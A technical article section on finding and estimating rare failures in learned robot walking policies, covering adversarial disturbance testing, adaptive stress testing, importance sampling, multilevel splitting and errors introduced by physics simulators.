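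Meng and colleagues report that these causes rarely occur alone. Sensor drift might coincide with a push, or a foot might slip during a control delay. They therefore included one to three causes in each of 81,920 simulated sequences, based on how often the causes had occurred together. Many of the simulated disturbances are large because the team wanted the robot to fall. Their work supports testing combinations, but it is weaker evidence that mild combinations are a common cause of real falls. Six causes make 15 pairs and 20 triples, and testers must also choose the size and timing of each disturbance.

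### Why domain randomisation is not a test

In the ANYmal recipe, a policy trained with domain randomisation is exposed to about 300,000 pushes, one every ten seconds over 830 hours of simulated walking. These pushes are not an independent test, because the training algorithm used them to adjust the policy until it could withstand them. If testers then draw 1,000 more pushes from the same range, they mostly confirm that the training worked.

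Recent training methods include many of the same disturbances as ordinary robustness tests. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), the simulated humanoid receives random pushes of 50 to 300 newtons during training, each lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *CrossBFM* (2026) describes humanoid training with a sudden change in speed every one to three seconds, along with randomised friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. Its evaluation runs turn off all of this randomisation, so conditions are milder than in training.

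New random episodes give a fair estimate of the failure probability under the randomised conditions and can expose a policy that trained badly, but they cannot reveal failures under conditions that both training and testing leave out. Shi and colleagues deliberately created such a gap by training an ANYmal policy only with pushes that came within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. A test drawn from those ranges would contain no sideways pushes. An adversary soon toppled the robot from one side. After the team retrained the policy against that attack, a second adversary toppled it from the other side.

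A policy can still fail when its training covers the same range of forces as the attack. The same team trained another policy with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without randomisation, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall.

Some developers now train robots with random disturbances that are closer to what an adversary would apply. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes training in which a small neural network turns the robot's current state into extra torques on its joints, so the disturbance can vary with the robot's stride. But the training program draws the network's weights at random at the start of each episode rather than searching for those most likely to cause a fall.

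### Retraining against the adversary

Training against the attacks can also improve the policy. Shi and colleagues continued training the Subterranean Challenge policy with a 5% chance that the robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the probability low because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. The added robustness had little effect on normal walking. On four types of terrain, average joint torque changed by less than 2 newton-metres and the error in following commands by less than 0.01 metres per second.

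New adversaries failed to topple the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot withstood these attacks while an operator also disturbed it. It also stayed upright on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance under the original policy.

A failed attack is only limited evidence that a controller is robust. Each training run tends to settle on one way of attacking, and Shi and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. By changing the reward, they trained adversaries that made the robot's body hit its own front leg or overloaded a knee motor. An adversary rewarded only for causing falls might never try these attacks. They also attacked only the robot's sense of its own body, not the policy's 208 terrain measurements, which could be wrong in many more ways.

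Controllers that are not learned can have such weaknesses too. An adversary with the same limits on commands and orientation errors also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot controlled by model predictive control. The robots and controllers differ too much for this result to show which type of controller is more fragile.

### Newer walking and flying policies

The weakness persists in at least some newer humanoid policies. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained for the Unitree G1 and compares domain randomisation with an adversary using the same kinds of disturbance within the same limits. The disturbances affected sensor readings, the robot's map of the ground, motor commands and joint torques. The success rates in simulation were as follows.

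| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Under random disturbances, domain randomisation looks like a large improvement. Under the adversary, it made no difference to the success rate.

Training also penalised this adversary for every step at which it interfered, so it had to be selective. In one example, it applied no disturbances on flat ground, then applied a few just as the robot was about to climb stairs, which made the robot fall. Random disturbances spread over the whole walk would mostly miss that moment. The 95.7% in the last row applies only to the attacks used in the comparison, and another adversary might find a weakness that those attacks missed.

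*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, under a trained disturbance. Without a safety filter, the robot stayed safe in only 16% of runs. However, a conventional path-following program directed it towards its goal, so the figure does not isolate a weakness in a learned policy.

It is still unclear whether ordinary tests miss such failures in flying robots. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained drone policies in simulated winds ranging from simple gusts to detailed turbulence, and tested them across that range. The choice of training wind made little difference for a hovering racing drone, and the policy trained with simple gusts performed best in every test. Huang concludes that robustness depended less on the realism of the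 wind than on how much control the drone's motors could exert. But the tests only sampled winds, and nobody searched for gusts timed to the drone's movements. They could therefore have missed failures, since the ANYmal policy also looked secure until someone searched for disturbances that would make it fail.

### Possible failures and likely ones

One objection to adversarial testing is that it shows only that a failure can happen. The adversary uses the robot's state to select the worst disturbance many times a second, whereas disturbances from wind, floors and operators are not selected to make the robot fall. If the sequence that causes the failure never occurs in use, a developer may be right to ignore it.

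Shi and colleagues compared the real ANYmal's estimate of its own orientation with motion-capture data while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at close to 3 degrees, the limit in the successful attack, and varied smoothly, as the adversary's did. Earlier research had found that such errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something disturbs the robot. The team concludes that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible".

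The measurements make the size and smoothness of the attack plausible, but they don't show how often errors of that size occur in the order, and with the commands, that cause a failure. The policy's good record in the field suggests that such combinations are rare. However, real disturbances also depend on the robot's state. A slipping foot can throw off the orientation estimate just when the robot is least stable, and an operator who sees it stumble may steer abruptly. Testers who draw sensor errors and commands independently will underestimate how often harmful combinations occur. Even a sequence too rare to appear in laboratory tests can cause regular falls in a large fleet.

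Results on real terrain offer some indirect evidence that the weaknesses the adversary found matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested two policies on the physical G1, with 20 trials on each of five surfaces and no adversary present. The policy trained with domain randomisation completed 64 of 100 trials, and the adversarially trained policy completed 90. On 16-centimetre stairs, the success rate rose from 45% to 85%. If the adversary had found only sequences that never occur in practice, removing those weaknesses should have made little difference. This evidence is inconclusive because the adversarially trained policy may also have benefited from the extra training.

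Some attacks put the robot in conditions that no controller could handle, such as a slope that is too steep, so the failure doesn't show that the policy is at fault. Kang and colleagues therefore rerun every failed case with a second, independently trained policy and count the failure only if the second policy succeeds. This check is conservative because it discards any weakness that the two policies share.

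Scores from a program that searches for failures cannot replace a failure rate. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained an adversary to choose among 20 changes to a robot arm's simulated workspace, such as a red table or a differently coloured cube. They define a change's "failure likelihood" as the probability that the adversary picks it. These probabilities add up to 1, so if the adversary is equally likely to pick any change, each one scores 5%, whether the arm fails under all of them or hardly ever. The scores only rank the changes for one policy.

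## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur are separate tasks, which *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) calls failure search and risk estimation. Failure search can stop at the first failure, but risk estimation has to approximate the true failure probability, so it needs examples of every type of failure that contributes much to that probability.

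Many tools search for failures but don't estimate how often they occur. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) lists three toolboxes that academic researchers commonly use to search for failures, and none of them estimates a failure probability.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. Unlike the adversary that toppled ANYmal, its search program loses points for improbable disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop with four steps:

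1. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a push or a sensor error.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, the policy responds, and the simulation moves on by one time step.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and reports whether a failure has occurred.
4. A reward function turns this information into a score, which the program uses to choose better disturbances.

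The program does not need to see inside the simulator or the policy. Its goal, in the version that *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives, is to maximise the probability of the whole episode, provided the episode ends in failure. That probability is a product over time steps, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum that reinforcement learning can handle:

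maximise Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ), subject to the episode ending in a failure,

where aₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state.

At first, the program rarely causes failures, so its reward also has to reflect how close each episode came to one. In the standard reward that *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes, an episode without a failure loses more points the further it was from failing, a measure called the miss distance. For a walking robot, this could be the gap between the body's lowest height and the height that counts as a fall. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also includes a fixed penalty for every episode that ends without a failure.

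*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also used a variant of the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. RTCA, the American aviation standards body, accepted a certification case for ACAS X that included the results. A robot maker could use the same variant after retraining a policy, to look for conditions in which the new version falls and the old one does not.

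Results depend on how well the program searches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search, and did so more efficiently. The tree search had therefore missed the most likely failure, and a better program might improve on the deep reinforcement learning result too. The search can also settle on one type of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright.

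Even if the program finds the most likely failure, the probability of that one episode can be far lower than the failure probability, which is the sum over all episodes that end in failure. In the earlier example of a robot that falls when seven successive random pushes each lie in the right 45-degree sector, about 1 episode in 22,000 ends in a fall. Any particular sequence of 100 push directions has a probability of only about 1 in 10⁹⁰, but an enormous number of these sequences lead to a fall.

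### Searching near the pass/fail boundary

Simulated episodes take time to run, so testers often fit a much faster statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results they already have. They use it to predict the outcome in untested conditions and to choose what to run next. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for each condition x. The uncertainty is larger where there are few results nearby.

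Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, treat each result as a 0 or a 1 and choose the condition with the lowest value of

S(x) = |m(x) − 0.5| − κ·σ(x).

The first part of the score is small where the surrogate's prediction is near the boundary between pass and failure, and the second favours conditions about which the surrogate has little information. The constant κ sets the balance between them. The program sometimes picks a condition at random instead of using the score, which makes it less likely to keep exploring one stretch of the boundary and miss failures elsewhere.

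Knowing the boundary helps a maker set operating limits, such as a maximum payload, but it does not give a failure probability.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses a simpler boundary search for robot arms. Kim works at AgentAI, the company that made the tool, and all the tests were in simulation. In the sampling study, a scripted controller picked up and placed objects with two arms. Each arm did 10,000 runs spread evenly over the chosen ranges of conditions, such as object mass. The study also varied friction for one arm, which then did another 10,000 runs in ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

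Kim used the results to fit a model that predicts failures. The extra runs raised its AUC, the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, from 0.754 to 0.780. The gain is small, and the two figures come from different sets of runs. Kim describes the second stage's 31.1% coverage of the boundary zone as an improvement, but uniform sampling within the same ranges would be expected to give about 40%. The boundary itself also contains an error. For a 1-kilogram object, Kim's formula gives a friction of 0.82 for a 50% success rate, while the text gives 0.62. The study is weak evidence about finding rare failures because failures were common in it. The arm used for the boundary search failed two-thirds of its first-stage runs.

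Kim also tested seven models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. All seven failed all 68 scenarios, while the scripted controller completed every one. One model had succeeded 97.65% of the time on a standard test in a different simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and rules out a fault in the test set-up because the scripted controller worked. But the objects, scenes and cameras also changed, and the scripted controller probably doesn't depend on the camera images or on how the models' outputs are converted into arm movements. A mistake in either could also have made all seven models fail.

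### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate the failure probability in normal use. They draw conditions from a proposal distribution Q, which favours danger, instead of the nominal distribution P. Each failure then counts according to its weight,

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and the estimate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(π, xᵢ),

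where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose floors are wet in 1% of episodes, and a robot falls in 10% of those episodes but never on dry floors. Its failure probability is 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain about one fall. If testers instead make the floor wet in half of the 1,000 episodes, they see about 50 falls. Each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 1 in 1,000. This estimate is much more precise because it is based on about 50 falls instead of one.

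A dry episode in the same test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A single fall on a dry floor would triple the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works badly when failures occur in conditions that the proposal undersamples.

If Q gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true failure probability. An adversary that always responds to a given state with the same disturbance does not meet this requirement, so testers cannot calculate a failure rate by weighting the falls it causes.

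When the conditions fully determine the outcome, the best proposal is

Q*(x) = P(x) · F(π, x) / p.

The ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling draws only failing conditions, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every episode then has weight p, the probability of failure, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p and all the failing conditions, but it shows that testers need the natural mix of failures, not only the most dramatic ones.

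The outcome often also depends on chance events during the episode. If P(x) is the nominal probability of starting from condition x and f(x) is the probability of failure from there, Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal distribution is proportional to P(x)·√f(x). Relative to nominal sampling, this gives a condition that always causes a failure ten times the weight of one that causes a failure 1% of the time. Using f(x) itself would give it a hundred times the weight and would sample too few mild conditions, which may cause most of the failures if they are common.

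Disturbances that change throughout an episode are harder to handle, because the weight is then a product of ratios, one for each time step. A 20-second episode with 50 disturbances a second has 1,000 such ratios. If the proposal makes each chosen disturbance 1% more likely than it is in use, the episode's weight is about 1 in 21,000, and at 2% it is about 1 in 400 million. Small changes in the proposal can therefore let a few episodes dominate the estimate.

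Corso and colleagues address this by training a neural network to choose disturbances based on the current state. They combine several such proposal distributions to cover different types of failure. On the pendulum, this was more accurate than ordinary sampling and needed fewer episodes, but a pendulum is far simpler than a walking robot.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues first showed that a search can make a learned policy's rare failures measurable. They trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing, starting each episode from a different pose, and counted a failure whenever the humanoid's head dropped below a fixed height. Training took just under 300,000 episodes. For the median of five policies, random testing needed an average of 110,000 episodes to find one failure.

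Training a failure predictor normally requires many examples of failure, but such a policy rarely fails. The team got their examples from training, when earlier versions of the policy fell more often. For each of the last 200,000 training episodes, they recorded the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training program added to the policy's actions, and whether the humanoid fell. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of a fall.

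To search for a failure, the program drew 10,000 starting poses from the nominal distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the humanoid stayed up, it drew 10,000 new poses and tried again. For the median policy, this found a failure after about 33 episodes. Training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

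A simpler approach is to rerun each policy from the starting poses that caused falls during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the median policy. One of the five policies no longer fell from any of those poses, although it still fell from others. A developer who replayed only old failures could have concluded that this policy was safe.

Estimating the failure probability took far more work than finding a failure. The team used the predictor to build a proposal distribution and needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000. In a car-racing simulator, where a failure was a collision with a wall, the predictor-based method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

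The estimates also helped to choose which version of a policy to release. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The estimator that used the predictor selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would typically have picked. Reliability went down as well as up during training, so the last version was not a safe default.

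All of this assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the idea with a failure probability of the form

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the condition x and h is the weakness of the version θ. The predictor can learn g from weak versions that fail often. It does not need an accurate h for the final version, because multiplying every prediction by the same number changes neither their ranking nor the estimate. But if a policy learns a faster step late in training, and that step slips on wet steel, the earlier versions contain no sign of the problem. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

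The humanoid test is a favourable case because only the starting pose varied between test conditions. The assumption may also be less reliable with newer training methods. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* describes a predictor of future safety cost that steers training towards risky terrain and events. ANYbotics has tried this approach in two production systems. If such training removes the failures that a predictor can foresee, a predictor may miss those that remain.

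### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of fairly common steps. It needs a graded score for each episode, such as the lowest height that the robot's body reached. Scher and colleagues use a version that works roughly as follows:

1. Run episodes drawn from the nominal distribution and find the score that separates the worse half from the better half.
2. Generate new conditions by randomly changing those in the worse half, keeping only changes that stay below this score.
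3. Find the score that splits the new episodes in half, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

If L₁, L₂ and so on are the increasingly narrow sets of bad episodes, the failure probability is

p = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · P(L₃ | L₂) · …

Each factor is about one half, so the method needs about log₂(1/p) levels to estimate a failure probability p. The DeepMind humanoid's failure probability of 1 in 110,000 would require 17 levels. With 1,000 independent episodes per level, or 17,000 episodes, the estimate would have a standard error of about 13%. Random testing would need about 6.5 million episodes for the same precision.

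Real tests save less than this because each new condition is made by changing an earlier one and so resembles it. Scher and colleagues discard some of the samples to reduce this resemblance, but the discarded episodes also take time to simulate. The score also has to change smoothly with the conditions. A walking robot's score may not, because a foot that just clears a step can lead to a very different outcome from one that just catches it.

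Scher and colleagues also require a known distribution of disturbances that does not depend on the robot's state. This requirement would exclude errors in the robot's orientation estimate caused by a slipping foot, unless the simulator models that effect separately. Uesato and colleagues used only pass-or-fail outcomes, so they did not compare their method with splitting.

### An upper bound that allows for a flawed search

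Dietrich and colleagues combine a boundary search with importance sampling and derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs. After the Gaussian process has found a region that seems prone to failure, their program draws conditions from the mixture

Q(x) = α · S(x) + (1 − α) · P(x),

where S covers the suspect region and P is the nominal distribution. Because part of the sample always comes from P, no weight can exceed

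W = 1 / (1 − α).

If half of the sample is nominal, for example, no failure counts more than twice. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then no higher than

p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/n) + 7W·ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the sample may have missed.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with conventional controllers. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. They calculated a set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared, then tested it with braking at only 3. Based on 100 million ordinary runs, the true failure probability was 0.00845. The new bound approached this value faster and more steadily than the standard one. Its error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, whereas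 the standard bound's error was inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

The improvement was smaller for the second system, a drone that had to stay between two heights. After a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The Gaussian process had missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues note that such inaccuracies reduce the benefit. They used α = 0.15, so 85% of the sample was still nominal.

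Neither system's failures were rare by the standards of a safety case, and the bound requires many episodes when failures are rarer. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/(n − 1). Showing that a robot fails at most once in 1,000 episodes therefore takes more than 8,600 episodes, even if none of them fails, compared with 2,995 under the 3/p rule. A different formula could reduce this number, but any bound that covers failures outside the suspect region needs at least as many nominal runs as an ordinary test, because those failures can appear only in the nominal part of the sample.

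### How an estimate can be precise and wrong

Suppose a robot has two types of failure. Type A, a fall on a steep ramp with a shifting load, has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode. Type B, a slip while turning on wet steel, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search finds A but misses B. The testers then run 10,000 episodes, half in the conditions that cause A and half drawn from the nominal distribution.

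If the robot always falls in the conditions for A, the testers see about 5,000 falls, each with a weight of about 0.00002. Their estimate is

5,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000.

The usual 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.98 to 1.02 in 100,000, but the true failure probability is 11 in 100,000, eleven times the estimate. More runs in the conditions for A would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

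The 5,000 nominal episodes are supposed to guard against this error, but the chance that they contain no failure of type B is

(1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of such test campaigns would produce the same low estimate with no sign of a problem. The rest would find at least one type B failure, each with a weight of about 2, and a single one raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, nearly double the true value. The estimates from many campaigns would average to the true value, but a developer normally runs only one campaign. The developer would need about 30,000 nominal episodes for a 95% chance of seeing type B at least once.

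Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen even when the proposal could, in principle, produce every type of failure. In their example, a normally distributed quantity causes a failure if it goes too far in either direction. The quantity could be a sideways push that topples a robot if it is at least 4 standard deviations to the right or 3.6 to the left. The tester knows only about falls to the right, so the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4.

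The estimate then settles at about a sixth of the true failure probability, because the proposal produces a large enough push to the left only about once in 70 trillion runs, too rarely for any developer to see one. The estimate is still unbiased because such a run would have a weight in the billions.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator covered the possible failures well, because its estimates would have varied widely if it had neglected one type. They could check this against 20 million ordinary episodes. A developer who could run that many episodes would not need importance sampling. Without such a check, the estimates may look stable because the neglected failures have not yet appeared.

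Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to enclose every failure, accepting that it will also enclose some safe conditions. This works if any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for payload but often false for pushes to a walking robot, because a small push at one point in the stride can do more harm than a larger push at another.

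### Which guarantees survive an incomplete search

Even if a search misses some failures, any failure it finds is a real failure of the policy in the simulator. Engineers can replay it, look for the cause and test a repair. However, they cannot conclude that it is the most likely failure, because the search may have missed a more likely one.

An importance sampling estimate also remains unbiased, as long as the proposal can produce the missed failures. But its confidence interval may be invalid, because testers calculate it from the spread of the results they have seen. Splitting has a similar weakness. If none of the episodes it keeps at an early level lead towards type B, later levels are unlikely to find it. According to Arief and colleagues, the precision of splitting depends on how well the random changes explore each level, and they knew of no proof that the complete method is efficient.

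Running an ordinary test alongside the search may not help. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the ordinary test's estimate if that test finds at least several failures, and the predictor's estimate otherwise. This limits wasted testing, but in the example with types A and B, the ordinary test would probably find no failures, and the developer would use the predictor's estimate, which is eleven times too low.

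The upper bound from Dietrich and colleagues still holds, because it allows for failures outside the suspect region. For the 10,000 episodes in the example, it gives about 17 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is above the true value of 1.1 in 10,000 but more than 170 times the estimate. The 3/p rule gives a tighter limit here. If the 5,000 nominal episodes contain no failures, the total probability of failures outside the conditions for A is at most about 6 in 10,000. The developer has learned a great deal about A from the search, but the limit on unknown failures still comes from the nominal episodes.

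Even this bound applies only to the simulator and nominal distribution used in the test. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, published by DNV, an assurance company that took part in the research, makes the same point.

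## How errors in a physics simulator distort test results

A physics simulator calculates a robot's motion in small time steps. At each step, the physics engine finds which surfaces are touching, calculates the forces on every part and updates the robot's position and speed. Each of these calculations simplifies the real machine. Some simplifications hide failures the real robot would have, and others produce failures it would not.

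The simulator's time step is a source of error. Chen and colleagues simulate their humanoid in steps of 5 milliseconds. A foot swinging at 2 metres per second moves 1 centimetre in that time, so an engine that checks for contact once per step may detect the foot hitting a stair edge late, or miss the contact. Shorter steps are more accurate but make the simulation slower to compute, and training needs hundreds of hours of simulated walking.

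### Contact and friction

Most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid, and many replace the area where two surfaces touch with a few points. In the standard friction model, a foot keeps its grip at such a point as long as

√(fₓ² + f_y²) ≤ μ · fₙ,

where fₓ and f_y are the horizontal forces, fₙ is the force pressing the foot down and μ is the friction coefficient. On a graph, this limit is a cone. To save time, engines often replace it with a flat-sided approximation, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the common simplifications of contact. If an engine limits fₓ and f_y separately, for example, a foot that pushes diagonally gets up to 41% more grip than the formula allows, which hides slips. A four-sided limit that fits inside the cone gives up to 29% less grip in some directions, and can produce slips that would not happen.

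The formula is also a simplification, because real friction changes with sliding speed, and dust or debris can change it from one step to the next. Simulators typically ignore this variation or represent it as simple random noise.

Physics engines also use simplified shapes to detect contact. For example, a steel grating modelled as a flat plate cannot catch a robot's toe. In simulated grasping, contact errors can create forces that wouldn't exist in reality, so a gripper may drop an object that it would hold in the real world, or hold one that would slip.

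### Motors and delays

For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* identifies motor behaviour and communication delays as the main reasons policies fail to transfer from simulation, and errors in ground contact as a further cause. In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag behind the command, their gears have some play, and their electronics cap the current. The available torque also falls with battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and depends on the battery's temperature and age.

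A simulator may allow more torque than the real robot can produce on a weak battery. Steady walking may never need the extra torque, but a quick step to recover from a stumble might, so the real robot can fall where the simulated one recovers. If the simulator's torque limit is too low, the simulated robot falls where the real one would not.

Delays matter for the same reason. A typical walking policy sends a command every 20 milliseconds. During a delay of that length, a robot tipping over at 2 radians per second tilts another 2.3 degrees. Real robots may also lose data packets or trigger protective stops, which simulators rarely include.

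Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, measured the combined effect of simulator errors on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot that they had trained to walk on its hind legs. The robot hardly drifted in simulation, but on hardware a command to walk 2 metres to one side also took it 1.2 metres forwards. Drifting that far beside a staircase could be dangerous even if the robot stays upright.

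### Soft ground, sensors and people

On sand or a thick mat, a foot sinks and may tilt, and the ground pushes back later than a hard floor would. A simulator with rigid ground does not reproduce the stumbles that result, so some testers apply random forces to the simulated robot instead. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs, while forces of up to 20 newtons pushed its ankles and feet in simulation. The simulated pushes moved the joints over a much wider and less regular range than the real course did. Such a simulation can produce falls that the course would never cause, and it still does not model a foot sinking into foam.

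Many simulators add independent random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading. Averaging ten such readings cuts the error to about a third. But real sensor errors often persist from one reading to the next, and if all ten readings are off by 2 degrees, so is their average. A policy that receives a history of readings can therefore learn to cope with simulated noise and still be misled by a real sensor that drifts. Depth cameras also tend to lose data where the distance changes suddenly, such as at the edge of a step.

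Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, compared simulated and real flights of an eight-rotor drone that used a neural network to estimate wind force. The estimates closely followed the wind in simulation, but in real flights they were much noisier and did not always match it, although the team could check them only against its own estimate of the real wind.

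People are harder to simulate than sensors. Simulators usually represent them as figures that follow set paths and have a few basic reactions. If these figures always step aside, a policy can learn to rely on this, and the test never includes a person who stops short or reaches out to steady a falling robot. Figures that walk blindly into the robot cause collisions that most real people would avoid.

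### Why passing in the training simulator is weak evidence

Errors like these would be less serious if they were unrelated to the policy under test. However, training favours policies that benefit from them. A policy's simulated return can be written as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

where J_real is its return on the real robot and e is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for a high J_sim and cannot tell whether an improvement comes from better walking or from a larger error.

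Choosing the best of even a few policies by simulated score noticeably overstates how well the chosen policy performs. Suppose that 20 policies are equally good in reality and that the simulator's errors for them are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The best simulated score will, on average, overstate that policy's real performance by almost 1.9 standard deviations of the error. Training adjusts the network thousands of times, so it has many more opportunities to favour errors that raise the score. Researchers call this simulation optimisation bias.

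A physics engine that gives too much grip to diagonal pushes may reward a gait that relies on them. The gait will keep passing tests in the same engine, because the extra grip is there too. Drawing new random episodes removes the luck of a particular test sample, but it does not change the engine's error. Adversarial testing and importance sampling in the same engine cannot expose slips that the engine fails to simulate either. Simulators learned from recorded data also have this problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies from three such simulators fell in every episode in a separate physics model, although they had scored higher in training than a policy that fell in only 10% of episodes.

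### Ranking trained networks for a real humanoid

Khor and Weng tested how well simulated scores predict which network will do best on hardware. They trained walking policies for the G1 in the Isaac Gym simulator and took 13 saved networks from two training runs. They ranked the networks by average reward while the real robot stepped on the spot, then compared that ranking with several from simulation. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

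Khor and Weng focused on the late stage of training, when the average reward has levelled off and saved networks may differ little. Ranking these networks by training reward correlated negatively with their real-world ranking. Tests in MuJoCo, a different physics engine, gave a positive correlation, but it was below 0.25, and adding a trained adversary to the simulation did not improve it. Ranking such similar networks is harder than telling a good policy from a bad one, but developers have to do it whenever they choose a network to release.

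Khor and Weng propose ranking networks by a pessimistic score. If q(s) is the share of simulated time that the robot spends in state s and ψ(s) is the reward there, their method looks for another distribution ρ that minimises

Σ ψ(s) · ρ(s), subject to Σ [ρ(s)²/q(s) − ρ(s)] ≤ k.

The constant k limits how far ρ can move from the simulated distribution. At k = 2.5, the score is no higher than the average reward over the worst 29% of simulated time. This favours networks that still perform fairly well in their worst moments in simulation.

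With k = 2.5, the correlation with the real ranking rose to 0.55. That was the best result among the values of k that Khor and Weng tried, and a developer would have to choose k without knowing the real ranking. Khor and Weng tested only five networks on the obstacle course. With a reward for overall performance, plain simulation ranked all five correctly. With a reward for stability alone, its correlation was −0.3, and the pessimistic score raised this to as much as 0.9. A random ranking would reach at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible rankings of five networks do.

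Khor and Weng also present a proof that the pessimistic score ranks networks at least as reliably as the plain simulated average, but this cannot be true in general. If the simulator were perfect, the plain average would rank every pair of networks correctly, while the pessimistic score could still reverse a pair if the better network had a few very bad moments. The method also gives no weight to states that never occurred in simulation. If the real robot falls on a wet floor but the simulated one never slips, the pessimistic score omits that fall whatever the value of k.

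### Why errors matter most near failure

During steady walking, a policy continually corrects small deviations, so a simulated robot and a real one can move almost identically even if the simulator is somewhat wrong. Once the robot has lost its footing, it behaves more like a pole tipping over. If the pole's mass is at height l, a small error in its angle grows over time t by a factor of about

e^(t·√(g/l)),

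where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 1 metre, the error grows 23-fold in a second. The robot is also more likely to slide, reach its torque limits or hit the ground with a knee or hand at such moments, and the engine's approximations are worst under these conditions.

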